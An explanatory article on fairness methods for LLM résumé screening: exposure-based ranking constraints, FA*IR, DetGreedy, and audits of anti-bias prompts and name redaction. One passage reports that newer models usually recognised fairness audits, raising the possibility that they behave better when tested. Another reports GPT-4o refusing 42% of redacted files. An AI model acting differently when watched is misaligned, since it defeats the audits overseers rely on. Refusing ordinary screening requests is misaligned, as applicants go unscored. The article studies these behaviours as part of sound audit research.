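Suppose an LLM scores ten candidates. The five from group A get 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, and the five from group B get 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72. Ranking by score puts all of A above all of B:

$$\text{A: } 1+0.63+0.50+0.43+0.39=2.95\qquad \text{B: } 0.36+0.33+0.32+0.30+0.29=1.60$$

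B gets 0.54 of A's exposure although its average score is 0.88 of A's. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, make the same point with three men and three women whose average relevance differs by only 0.03. (They report that the women get 30% less exposure, but their formula gives 45%.)

The discount is an assumption about how recruiters read. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, reject it because it falls too slowly and flattens out towards the bottom of the list. They assume instead that attention shrinks by a constant proportion from each place to the next. If each place got 80% of the attention of the one above, B's share would be 0.33 of A's rather than 0.54. Instead of assuming a discount, a vendor can run an experiment to measure how often recruiters look at each position.

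### A minimum number in every prefix

FA\*IR, the algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues, sets a minimum number of people from one protected group in every *prefix* of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. The designer chooses the group, a target proportion $p$ and a significance level $\alpha$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each prefix of length $k$, find the smallest number $m$ that passes a binomial test:

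$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}>\alpha$$

The left-hand side is the probability of getting $m$ or fewer protected candidates if each place went to a protected candidate independently with probability $p$.

2. Sort each group separately by score.
3. Fill the list from the top. If the next prefix would otherwise fall below its minimum, take the best remaining protected candidate. If not, take the best remaining candidate from either group.

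Take B as the protected group, with $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The probability that three fair coin tosses produce nobody from B is 12.5%, so the first three places need no one from B. For four tosses it is 6.25%, which is below 10%, so the first four places need at least one. The full set of minimums is:

| First $k$ places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
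| Minimum from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The original list breaks these minimums only at the fourth and fifth places, so FA\*IR moves B's best candidate from sixth place to fourth and two candidates from A drop one place each. The repaired order is AAABAABBBB, which raises the ratio of B's exposure to A's only from 0.54 to 0.58.

These minimums do not correct for running several tests on the same list. A list built from fair coin tosses would fail at least one of the ten tests about 13% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the threshold for each test, which makes it more lenient. With a target of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.031 for a list of 40 and to 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. For short lists, there may be no threshold that gives exactly the intended error rate.

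Coin tosses also model a small pool poorly, because their odds stay the same as candidates are placed. In the repaired list, A's last candidate is in sixth place, so the last four places all go to B. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with a random draw from the actual candidates, and so uses a hypergeometric test. The difference matters once the shortlist exceeds about a tenth of the pool. For the ten candidates at the same 0.1 level, the new test requires someone from B by third place. The order becomes AABAABBABB, and B's exposure rises to 0.64 times A's.

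FA\*IR does not test whether a group's low scores are justified. Zehlike and colleagues assume the designer has already decided that they are not. The repair puts a candidate from B with a score of 0.80 above two from A with 0.84 and 0.82. This corrects an error if the LLM scored B too low, but if the scores are accurate, it gives B an advantage. One person can drop many places even when the overall quality of the ranking barely changes. In a test on COMPAS data, Zehlike and colleagues selected the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending. FA\*IR raised the share of African Americans from 25% to 46% and lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 1.4%, but the person who lost most dropped 319 places.

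### Equal exposure through a lottery

Singh and Joachims constrain exposure directly. Often no single order gives two groups exactly equal exposure, so their method chooses probabilities. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that candidate $i$ appears in place $j$, $u_i$ the candidate's score and $v_j$ the exposure of that place. The method solves

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j}u_iP_{ij}v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=1,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,$$

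together with the fairness constraint, which here is equal average exposure:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_jP_{ij}v_j=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_jP_{ij}v_j$$

The objective and constraints are linear in $P$, so standard software finds the optimum quickly. The result is a table of probabilities, but a recruiter needs a single ranked list. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table is a weighted mixture of complete rankings. The software computes this mixture and draws one ranking at random, using the weights as probabilities.

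For the ten candidates, one optimal solution is a fair coin toss between ABABABABAB and BABABABABA. Both groups get the same exposure on average, but in any single draw the group that starts in second place gets 0.80 times the other's exposure. This is a minor problem for a platform that shows the candidates to hundreds of employers. But an employer with one vacancy sees only one draw, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that fairness on average may not be acceptable in high-stakes settings such as hiring.

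The same program can handle other constraints. One makes each group's exposure proportional to its average score. B would then get 0.88 of A's exposure, and the order starting with B would come up about 22% of the time. Another makes expected clicks proportional to average score. Singh and Joachims call these constraints "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", but the terms have different meanings in discrimination law. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the program to shortlists that have room for only some of the candidates, by allowing a candidate to be left off the list.

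The choice between equal and proportional exposure depends on how far the vendor trusts the scores. Equal exposure ignores the scores when it compares the groups. In the example with three men and three women, Singh and Joachims lowered the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03, and equal exposure produced the same ranking as before, with an unsuitable person in roughly every second place. Proportional exposure avoids this, but if the LLM underrates B, it gives B less exposure as a result.

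Proportional exposure may also be impossible. Even when B's candidates fill the last five places, B gets 54% of A's exposure, so no ranking can be proportional if B's average score is less than 54% of A's. In such cases, Singh and Joachims suggest adding more candidates to the list.

Ranking constraints can also be based on uncertainty in the scores instead of group membership. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) requires that each person's chance of being ranked in the top $k$ be at least a set fraction of the probability that they truly belong there. If the LLM can barely tell two candidates apart, each then has some chance of getting the higher place, whatever their groups.

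### Greedy re-ranking to target proportions

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a simpler approach, which LinkedIn uses in its search tool for recruiters (the section on deployed systems covers its field test). The designer sets a target proportion $p_g$ for every group $g$. In the first $k$ places, each group should have at least $\lfloor p_gk\rfloor$ people and at most $\lceil p_gk\rceil$, which are $p_gk$ rounded down and up. The basic algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time:

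1. If any group would fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups in that position.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

With targets of one half, first place goes to A's best candidate. Second place must go to B, because the top two must include one person from each group. Repeating this gives ABABABABAB and raises B's exposure to 0.80 of A's. A minimum of $p_gk$ rounded down is much stricter than a statistical test, which allows for chance variation.

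DetGreedy can fail with four or more groups, because two groups' minimums can each require another person at the same place in the ranking, which only one person can fill. A second algorithm, DetConstSort, adds candidates as their groups' minimums come due, then moves each one up past lower-scoring people as long as nobody drops below the last place their group's minimum allows. Geyik and colleagues proved that this always meets the minimums if each group has enough candidates.

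The target determines which kind of fairness the list achieves. Setting it to each group's share of all candidates produces a form of statistical parity, while setting it to each group's share of the qualified candidates approximates equal opportunity. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. This is practical but generous, since matching a search doesn't show that someone can do the job.

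### Presence and attention are different goals

The table compares the methods on the ten candidates. The last column shows how much each order reduces the sum of score times exposure, the quantity that the linear program maximises.

| Rule | Order | B's exposure relative to A's | Members of B in first five places | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | AAAAABBBBB | 0.54 | 0 | none |
| FA\*IR, uncorrected | AAABAABBBB | 0.58 | 1 | 0.06% |
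| DetGreedy | ABABABABAB | 0.80 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Equal-exposure lottery | ABABABABAB or BABABABABA | 1.00 on average | 2 or 3 | 1.4% |

FA\*IR does little for B's exposure because its goal is instead to ensure that a recruiter sees some members of the protected group wherever they stop reading. A recruiter who reads only five names sees one person from B on the repaired list instead of none.

An exposure constraint doesn't guarantee that both groups appear near the top of every ranking. Choosing between AAAAABBBBB and BBBBBAAAAA by coin toss gives the groups equal exposure on average, but half the time the first five places contain nobody from B. A vendor should therefore choose a prefix rule if recruiters read down the list and stop at an unknown point, and an exposure rule if it is concerned with how attention is divided between groups over many searches.

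Equal exposure for groups can also hide large differences within them. The order BAAAAABBBB gives B 97% of A's exposure and passes the uncorrected FA\*IR test, but four of B's five members are in the last four places. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern in recommender systems, where methods with similar overall inequality differed in whether it lay mostly between groups or within them. They separated the two using the Generalized Entropy Index, an established inequality measure from welfare economics.

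### Scores and ties

All these methods rely on the LLM's scores to choose people within a group. FA\*IR and the greedy algorithms promote the highest-scoring members of B. If the LLM underrates older members of B, the constraint will mostly help younger ones, and a check of group proportions will not reveal the problem.

Ties are common when an LLM grades résumés on a short scale, and isotonic regression creates more of them. Suppose all ten candidates get the same grade, and the software lists them in the order their résumés were uploaded. If A's résumés were uploaded first, B gets 0.54 times A's exposure despite the equal grades. Shuffling tied candidates would remove this gap on average, without placing anyone below a lower-scoring candidate.

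Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026) warn in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* that arbitrary tie-breaking can favour one group. Their method takes a ranking with ties and looks for the closest ranking that meets *pairwise statistical parity*, meaning that members of each group are equally likely to rank above members of the other. Distance is the number of pairs whose order reverses or that become tied or untied. The method breaks ties only where this helps meet parity. Nigam and colleagues provide an exact algorithm and a faster approximate one, which they tested on synthetic data with two groups. The result may still contain ties, so a vendor that displays one name per line also needs a rule for ordering tied candidates.

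### Errors in group labels

A vendor that doesn't know candidates' race or gender may try to infer them from names or photographs. In the ten-candidate example, if the software mistakes any one of the top four candidates for a member of B, the original list passes every FA\*IR test and the order stays the same.

Ghosh and colleagues studied this problem with DetConstSort and five inference tools, using simulations and real rankings of chess players, start-up founders and equestrians. Less accurate inference made the results less fair, and some re-ranked lists were less fair than the originals. All five founders whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian men. In the equestrian ranking, some tools misclassified white women as Asian men, so the re-ranking moved these women up sharply while actual Asian men remained under-represented. It also put Hispanic men at a disadvantage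 that they did not have in the original ranking. The usual measure of ranking quality stayed high whether or not the re-ranking had worked, so a vendor that monitored only quality would not have noticed a failure. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate.

Current tools for inferring race still make many mistakes. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested them on almost 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The best tool that labelled everyone was right 78.5% of the time. The LLM Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and was right for 89.3% of those, but it disproportionately failed to label older Black voters. A re-ranking algorithm could not count people without labels towards their group's minimum.

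Using probabilities instead of definite labels avoids some of the damage. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) limits the *expected* number of people from each group in every prefix of the ranking. This method comes close to the intended proportions with high probability, and the paper proves that no method can do much better. For equal representation, the unavoidable error in the first $k$ places is on the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$. For example, if every candidate is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the first two will belong to the same group half the time, whatever the order. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the top of the list, where exposure is greatest. It also requires accurate probabilities and errors that are independent between people.

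### Intersecting groups

Meeting separate constraints on gender and race does not protect people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. A shortlist of two Black men and two white women is half Black and half female but includes no Black women. Geyik and colleagues address this by treating each combination, such as women over 50, as a separate group. If every combination is represented proportionally, the broader groups are too.

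The drawback of combining characteristics is that the groups become small, and rules that count whole people require little for small groups. For a combination that makes up 5% of the pool, the greedy rule requires nobody before 20th place, and the uncorrected FA\*IR test at the 0.1 level requires nobody before 45th. The framework of Mehrotra and Vishnoi accepts overlapping groups directly, but someone still has to list them. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) shows that lists balanced by age and sex are not guaranteed to be balanced on a characteristic left out of the constraint, in this case housing status. It proposes adding random noise to the ranking, which can improve the balance on unspecified characteristics.

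### Enough candidates in the pool

A re-ranking algorithm can only rearrange the people it receives. If the search stage had sent FA\*IR eight people from A and two from B, it could not meet its minimum of three people from B by ninth place. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) points out that in recommender systems in general, later re-ranking can't bring back candidates relevant to one group if the retrieval stage systematically leaves them out. A vendor could lower the target to match the two people from B who remain, and the list would then pass its fairness test even though the search had excluded others from B.

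## Counterfactual audits of anti-bias prompts

Thresholds and ranking constraints act on scores the LLM has already produced. A simpler approach is to tell the LLM, before it scores anyone, not to discriminate. An anti-bias prompt takes minutes to write, works on closed-weight models, and requires no records of applicants' race or gender. Researchers have tested such prompts with matched files to measure how much of the counterfactual gap remains.

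### Early success in short scenarios

In an influential early test, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had an LLM write yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as approving a mortgage or granting parole, each with a paragraph describing a person. Yes was always the better outcome for the person described. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 questions. In a second version, they used names to signal race and gender instead of stating them.

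They measured the gap in log-odds, using the probability $p$ that the model gave to answering yes:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{reference}}}{1-p_{\text{reference}}}$$

The reference person was a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 means that when he has a 50% chance of a yes, the other person has a 73% chance. Without any anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were smaller when only a name indicated race.

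Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the questions. In some, they told the model that demographics must not influence the decision, using the word "really" one, two or four times. In others, they asked it to think aloud about how to avoid bias. Two approaches worked especially well: telling the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, and telling it that the demographic details were there because of a technical quirk and asking it to imagine a profile without them. Both lowered the score, averaged over seven attributes, to about 0.15. The answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model had not begun to answer every question alike.

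Even a score of 0.15 adds almost 4 percentage points to a 50% chance. At the 24% contact rate in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, it would add 2.8 points, slightly more than the racial gap they found among large US employers. Rewriting the questions in a different style, such as emotional language or a formal list, moved the score about as much as switching between anti-bias instructions. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés might give different results.

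### Real résumés and a named employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with up to 120 real résumés from information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every run included one of four instructions:

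- a *legal reminder* that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal;
- a *two-way warning*, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring disadvantaged groups as well as against penalising them;
- an *assumptions check*, which asked the model to question requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups;
- an *equal-opportunity statement* of several paragraphs, which warned that LLMs can favour one group even with good intentions.

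The gaps were close to zero when the prompt contained nothing else. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the employer's careers page. All seven models they tested this way favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The table gives the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points, when the employer was Meta and the model answered only yes or no.

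| Model | Legal reminder | Two-way warning | Assumptions check | Equal-opportunity statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
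| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

No instruction was best for every model. The legal reminder left GPT-4o with almost no gap but Mistral with one of the largest in the table. The two-way warning worked well for Mistral but poorly for Gemini. Each figure comes from only 216 to 240 files per race, so differences of a few points between instructions may be due to chance.

Some of the increase comes from a lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting, which leaves little room for a gap, but only 40% with Meta's details in the prompt. Measuring the gap in log-odds corrects for this. Under the equal-opportunity statement, Mistral's gap rose from 5.1 to 13.0 points, but only from 0.38 to 0.52 in log-odds. Under the legal reminder, it rose from zero to 14.4 points, or 0.62 in log-odds, so the lower acceptance rate does not explain the whole increase.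 Most employers reject most applicants, so a test in which nearly everyone passes can make an instruction look more effective than it is.

Because the diversity language on Meta's careers page might have caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted it in tests of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. Gaps of similar size remained. Text from the software company Palantir, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

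Every run included an instruction, so the study shows how much bias remained despite the prompts, but not how much bias the prompts removed. Measuring an instruction's effect requires running the same files with and without it, as in the Japanese and mortgage audits below.

### Reasoning before the answer

Karvonen and Marks also asked models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, with an anti-bias instruction and Meta's details still in the prompt. Gemini's average gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.1. They then added a selection rule telling the models that the company could interview only ten of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. Gemini's gap rose back to 7.4 points. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used here because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the rule, rose from 2.4 to 7.8 points. GPT-4o's gap rose only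 from 3.9 to 4.6 points.

The written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also ran Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with a looser selection rule, and found no mention of demographics in its reasoning on the 63 résumés where the decision changed with the name and pronouns. In one example, a résumé described a long military career in IT. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it cited a lack of modern technology experience and rejected the candidate. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

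Asking a model for reasons can also change how many candidates pass. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 résumés. Asking for a reason, adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and doing both all failed to reduce gender gaps consistently. Asking for a reason also made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An employer that added this request to make its system fairer could end up with a shorter shortlist.

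### Instructions to ignore a name

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested, in Japanese, whether naming the exact thing to ignore gives better results. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and presented each one under twelve male and twelve female first names, for two roles. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 under three conditions (no instruction, an instruction, and removal of the name), for a total of 43,200 calls.

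The instruction told the model to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. On average, female names scored 0.162 points higher than male names without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it.

Hoffstedde and colleagues report the effect for each model as the average difference between female and male scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With the instruction, the effect fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.15 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3. It rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose preference for female names was statistically significant only with the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an effect of 0.34 without the instruction and still significantly favoured female names when told to ignore them.

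Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction. Their interval for the change runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction could have done anything from cutting the bias by about two fifths to making it slightly worse. They tested only one wording, and another might do better. Removing the name, by contrast, eliminated nearly all of the bias in the models they could test, as the next section explains.

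### Instructions to ignore a neighbourhood

The largest of these tests concerns mortgages. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used real US applications from 2023 that lenders had denied, all for homes in neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each application with the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan and debts stayed the same, and only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents changed. The paired neighbourhoods had similar but not always identical incomes, so neighbourhood income may account for a little of the gap between the two versions.

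This produced 8,373 pairs. Four open-weight models decided each case under four conditions:

- no anti-bias instruction;
- a general reminder of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending;
- an explicit instruction that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons;
- a role as a fair-lending examiner, for whom such influence would be illegal proxy discrimination.

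With no instruction, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application an average of 12.0 percentage points more often. It denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0% of the same applications for white neighbourhoods. The explicit instruction cut the average gap to 5.6 points, the largest reduction in the study, but the examiner role raised it to 14.1.

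Other models responded differently. The explicit instruction widened Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 points to 4.6, and the reminder of the law widened it to 6.8, while the examiner role narrowed it to 3.8. In a version of Llama trained on financial text, the gap fell from 8.8 points to 8.2 with the explicit instruction but rose to 9.7 with the examiner role. The examiner role also widened Mistral-7B's gap, from 0.6 points to 1.8. A lender that chose its prompt by testing one model could therefore widen the gap by using that prompt with another.

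The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from the nine standard codes that US lenders report. An applicant whose denial is coded "Other" doesn't learn what to fix or dispute. Agarwal and colleagues looked at pairs in which the model denied both versions, across 60 combinations of model, state and group. Without an instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of the 60 combinations. The reminder of the law raised this to 35, and the examiner role raised it to 29.

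A fairness instruction can make a disparity harder to see. The reminder of the law led Qwen to give fewer reasons for denying applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for denying the white version (4.39 on average against 5.21). But Qwen gave "Other" as a reason in 68.1% of these denials, against 41.7% for the white version. The explicit instruction that halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap in denials also led the model to cite credit history more often for applications from minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about it.

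Several features of the audit may have made the prompts look less effective than they would be in practice. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones. Agarwal and colleagues also sent every prompt in one fixed chat format instead of the one each model was trained on. This can weaken a model's response to the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and, here, the anti-bias text. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file. The first two problems do not apply to the gaps Karvonen and Marks found in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

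### Where instructions help, and whether newer models need them

Anti-bias instructions sometimes work well. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026), three small models recommended jobs to 300 job-site users and news to 300 news readers, based on what they had applied for or read. The prompt referred to each person neutrally as "this user", or by a pronoun or a social role such as "a senior citizen". Rotar and colleagues measured how far the recommendations shifted from the neutral ones and how unequal this shift was across groups. Instructing Llama 3.1 to reflect on possible biases reduced this inequality between age groups by 74% in its job recommendations.

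In Gemma 2's job recommendations, the same kind of instruction narrowed a large age gap but widened a small gender gap. Without an instruction, the difference between the most and least affected age groups was 0.571 on a measure of overlap between lists, and all three anti-bias prompts reduced it to between 0.360 and 0.467. The difference between genders was only 0.061 without an instruction, and all three prompts nearly tripled it, to between 0.167 and 0.180. This suggests that an instruction may be most useful against a large gap and risky where the gap is already small, although recommending jobs to a user is a different task from screening applicants.

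Many current models show only small demographic gaps even without an anti-bias instruction, at least in simple tests. Gao and colleagues used no anti-bias prompt in their fourteen-model audit, and GPT-5.4-mini, for example, showed no significant difference by race or gender. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The hiring, lending and medical triage files differed only in the name, and the prompts were short and contained no anti-bias instruction. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

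In prompts like these, an anti-bias instruction has little bias to remove. But Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap in short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran did not add a company description or a top-10% rule, so their results do not show whether newer models would stay even-handed in a realistic hiring prompt.

The newer models also usually recognised an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them requests containing four files that were identical except for names associated with different races, and asked an open question about the purpose of each request. The models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. If models answer more carefully when they recognise a test, an audit will understate their bias in ordinary use. An anti-bias instruction might worsen this problem by making the purpose of the test more obvious.

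Some recent models still respond strongly to identity when a user states it. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, what salary, raise or price an Indian technology worker should expect or ask for. It varied only the user's stated caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town. The answers differed by 20.2% on average. This average ignores the direction of each difference, so it includes some instability unrelated to group membership. Still, the result means that a vendor can't assume a model that ignores names will also ignore other signals or be fair in other tasks.

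### Why an instruction is a weak control

Statistical parity and equal opportunity are properties of a set of decisions, but an LLM that reads one file at a time makes only one decision. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, an LLM that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore group membership would still pass 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. To equalise the numbers, it would need a count of how many people from each group had already passed, which the file doesn't contain. Even the counterfactual gap depends on a second file that the model never receives. Software that sets a threshold or re-ranks a list has all the scores and can calculate the result.

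Karvonen and Marks instructed the models to select roughly the top 10% of IT professionals, which is also a statement about a population. Averaged over the four anti-bias prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% of the candidates, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%. The résumés may not have been typical of the profession, so 10% was not necessarily the right acceptance rate. But if three models given the same rule and résumés differ this much in how many candidates they accept, a vendor has little reason to expect the wording of a prompt to control the difference between groups.

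A vendor could put all the candidates into one prompt so that the model can compare them, but then the order of the files matters. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, being listed first improved a candidate's place by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured.

The strength of an instruction also can't be adjusted predictably, although Tamkin and colleagues describe their prompts as a dial for controlling discrimination. A vendor that wants to reduce a gap from 4 points to 1 can calculate how far to move a threshold, but not how many times to write "really" in a prompt. Making the instruction longer and more detailed did not reliably strengthen it either. Karvonen and Marks's equal-opportunity statement, by far the longest of the four, left a larger gap for Gemini than the two-sentence legal reminder did.

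An anti-bias instruction may have a different effect in use than it had in a test. The model processes it together with the job description, the résumé and the answer format, and changing any of these can alter its effect. When Karvonen and Marks kept the same four instructions but replaced Meta with General Motors and added the selection rule, Gemma-2 27B's average gap rose from 2.1 to 5.3 points and Mistral's fell from 11.6 to 5.8. *DeFrame* (2026) reports a similar weakness in fairness tests more generally. Existing debiasing prompts reduced bias, but models could still appear fair when a question was worded one way and biased when it was worded another. A vendor would need to repeat its audit whenever an employer changed the job description.

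Prompts can also overcorrect, because a general call for fairness doesn't tell the model which group it currently favours. In the audit by Gerszberg and colleagues, most models were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less. The anti-bias prompts worked best on pay, the one measure on which the models favoured men. This may have been because the prompts mainly shifted answers in women's favour, but the study did not test that explanation. Rotar and colleagues found a clearer case of overcorrection when a prompt that referred to the user as "her" and asked for fairness produced mainly news about women.

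Telling a model not to overcorrect does not always work. The two-way warning and the equal-opportunity statement both told models not to favour disadvantaged groups, but gaps of 1.8 to 13.0 points in favour of Black candidates remained when the employer was Meta. Asking a model to check its own answers can also make them worse. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that prompting three standard models to correct themselves lowered their scores on a set of fairness and reasoning tests by 6.7 to 13.5 points, partly through overcorrection. A model specially trained to correct itself improved slightly.

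Finally, an instruction leaves all the information in the file, including proxies for traits such as race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard University or at a mostly white university such as Georgetown. With the anti-bias instructions in place and Meta as the employer, Mistral still preferred the candidates from Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. A candidate's college may also signal other things, such as prestige, but editing the model's internal representation of race removed most of the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

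*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested a simpler instruction, that identical candidates should receive identical scores, on four small models using 4,100 anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural clues to ethnicity and gender. The instruction lowered the average disparity between the best- and worst-scoring groups only from 0.067 to 0.061. The models do not treat résumés as identical when they list different hobbies or languages, even if those differences are irrelevant to the job.

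## Counterfactual audits of removing demographic information

An anti-bias prompt leaves the applicant's name in the file and asks the LLM to ignore it. A vendor can instead withhold the information in two ways. *Redaction*, a system-level control, deletes names and other details from the text before the LLM reads it. Activation editing, a model-level intervention, leaves the text unchanged and neutralises group membership in the numbers the LLM computes while reading. Both are group-blind, since they treat every applicant's file the same way.

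### Deleting the name

Hoffstedde and colleagues ran their Japanese résumés through OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source program that finds personal details in text, and replaced each name with a placeholder. The filter missed no names. In the models they could analyse, a visible female name raised the score by 0.139 points, and redaction cut this effect by 0.135 points. Redaction barely changed scores overall.

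Redaction succeeded almost completely because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the first name. After redaction, the LLM received the same text twice, so only chance could produce a gap. The experiment confirms that the name caused the bias in these résumés and that software can reliably find Japanese names. It doesn't show how redaction would affect real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their names.

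Redaction does not remove random variation in scores. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, identical résumés received identical scores in only 83% of comparisons.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests, so Hoffstedde and colleagues excluded it from the analysis. They attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter reacting to the placeholder, which labelled the candidate as a private person. An applicant whose file the model refuses gets no score, so a vendor needs to test how its LLM handles redacted files before relying on redaction. A plainer placeholder, such as an applicant number, might avoid the problem, but the study tested only one placeholder.

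### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

Men and women may describe similar careers in different words. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 public résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

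The researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés, varying the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns to separate their effects. Male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role and in one of four in the expert role. Where their effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and redacting them would have left the rest.

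That remainder may not be gender bias. A technical lead and a people manager do different work, and a model might set higher pay for one without inferring gender. An LLM also wrote the phrases, and nobody checked with human readers how strongly they suggest a man or a woman.

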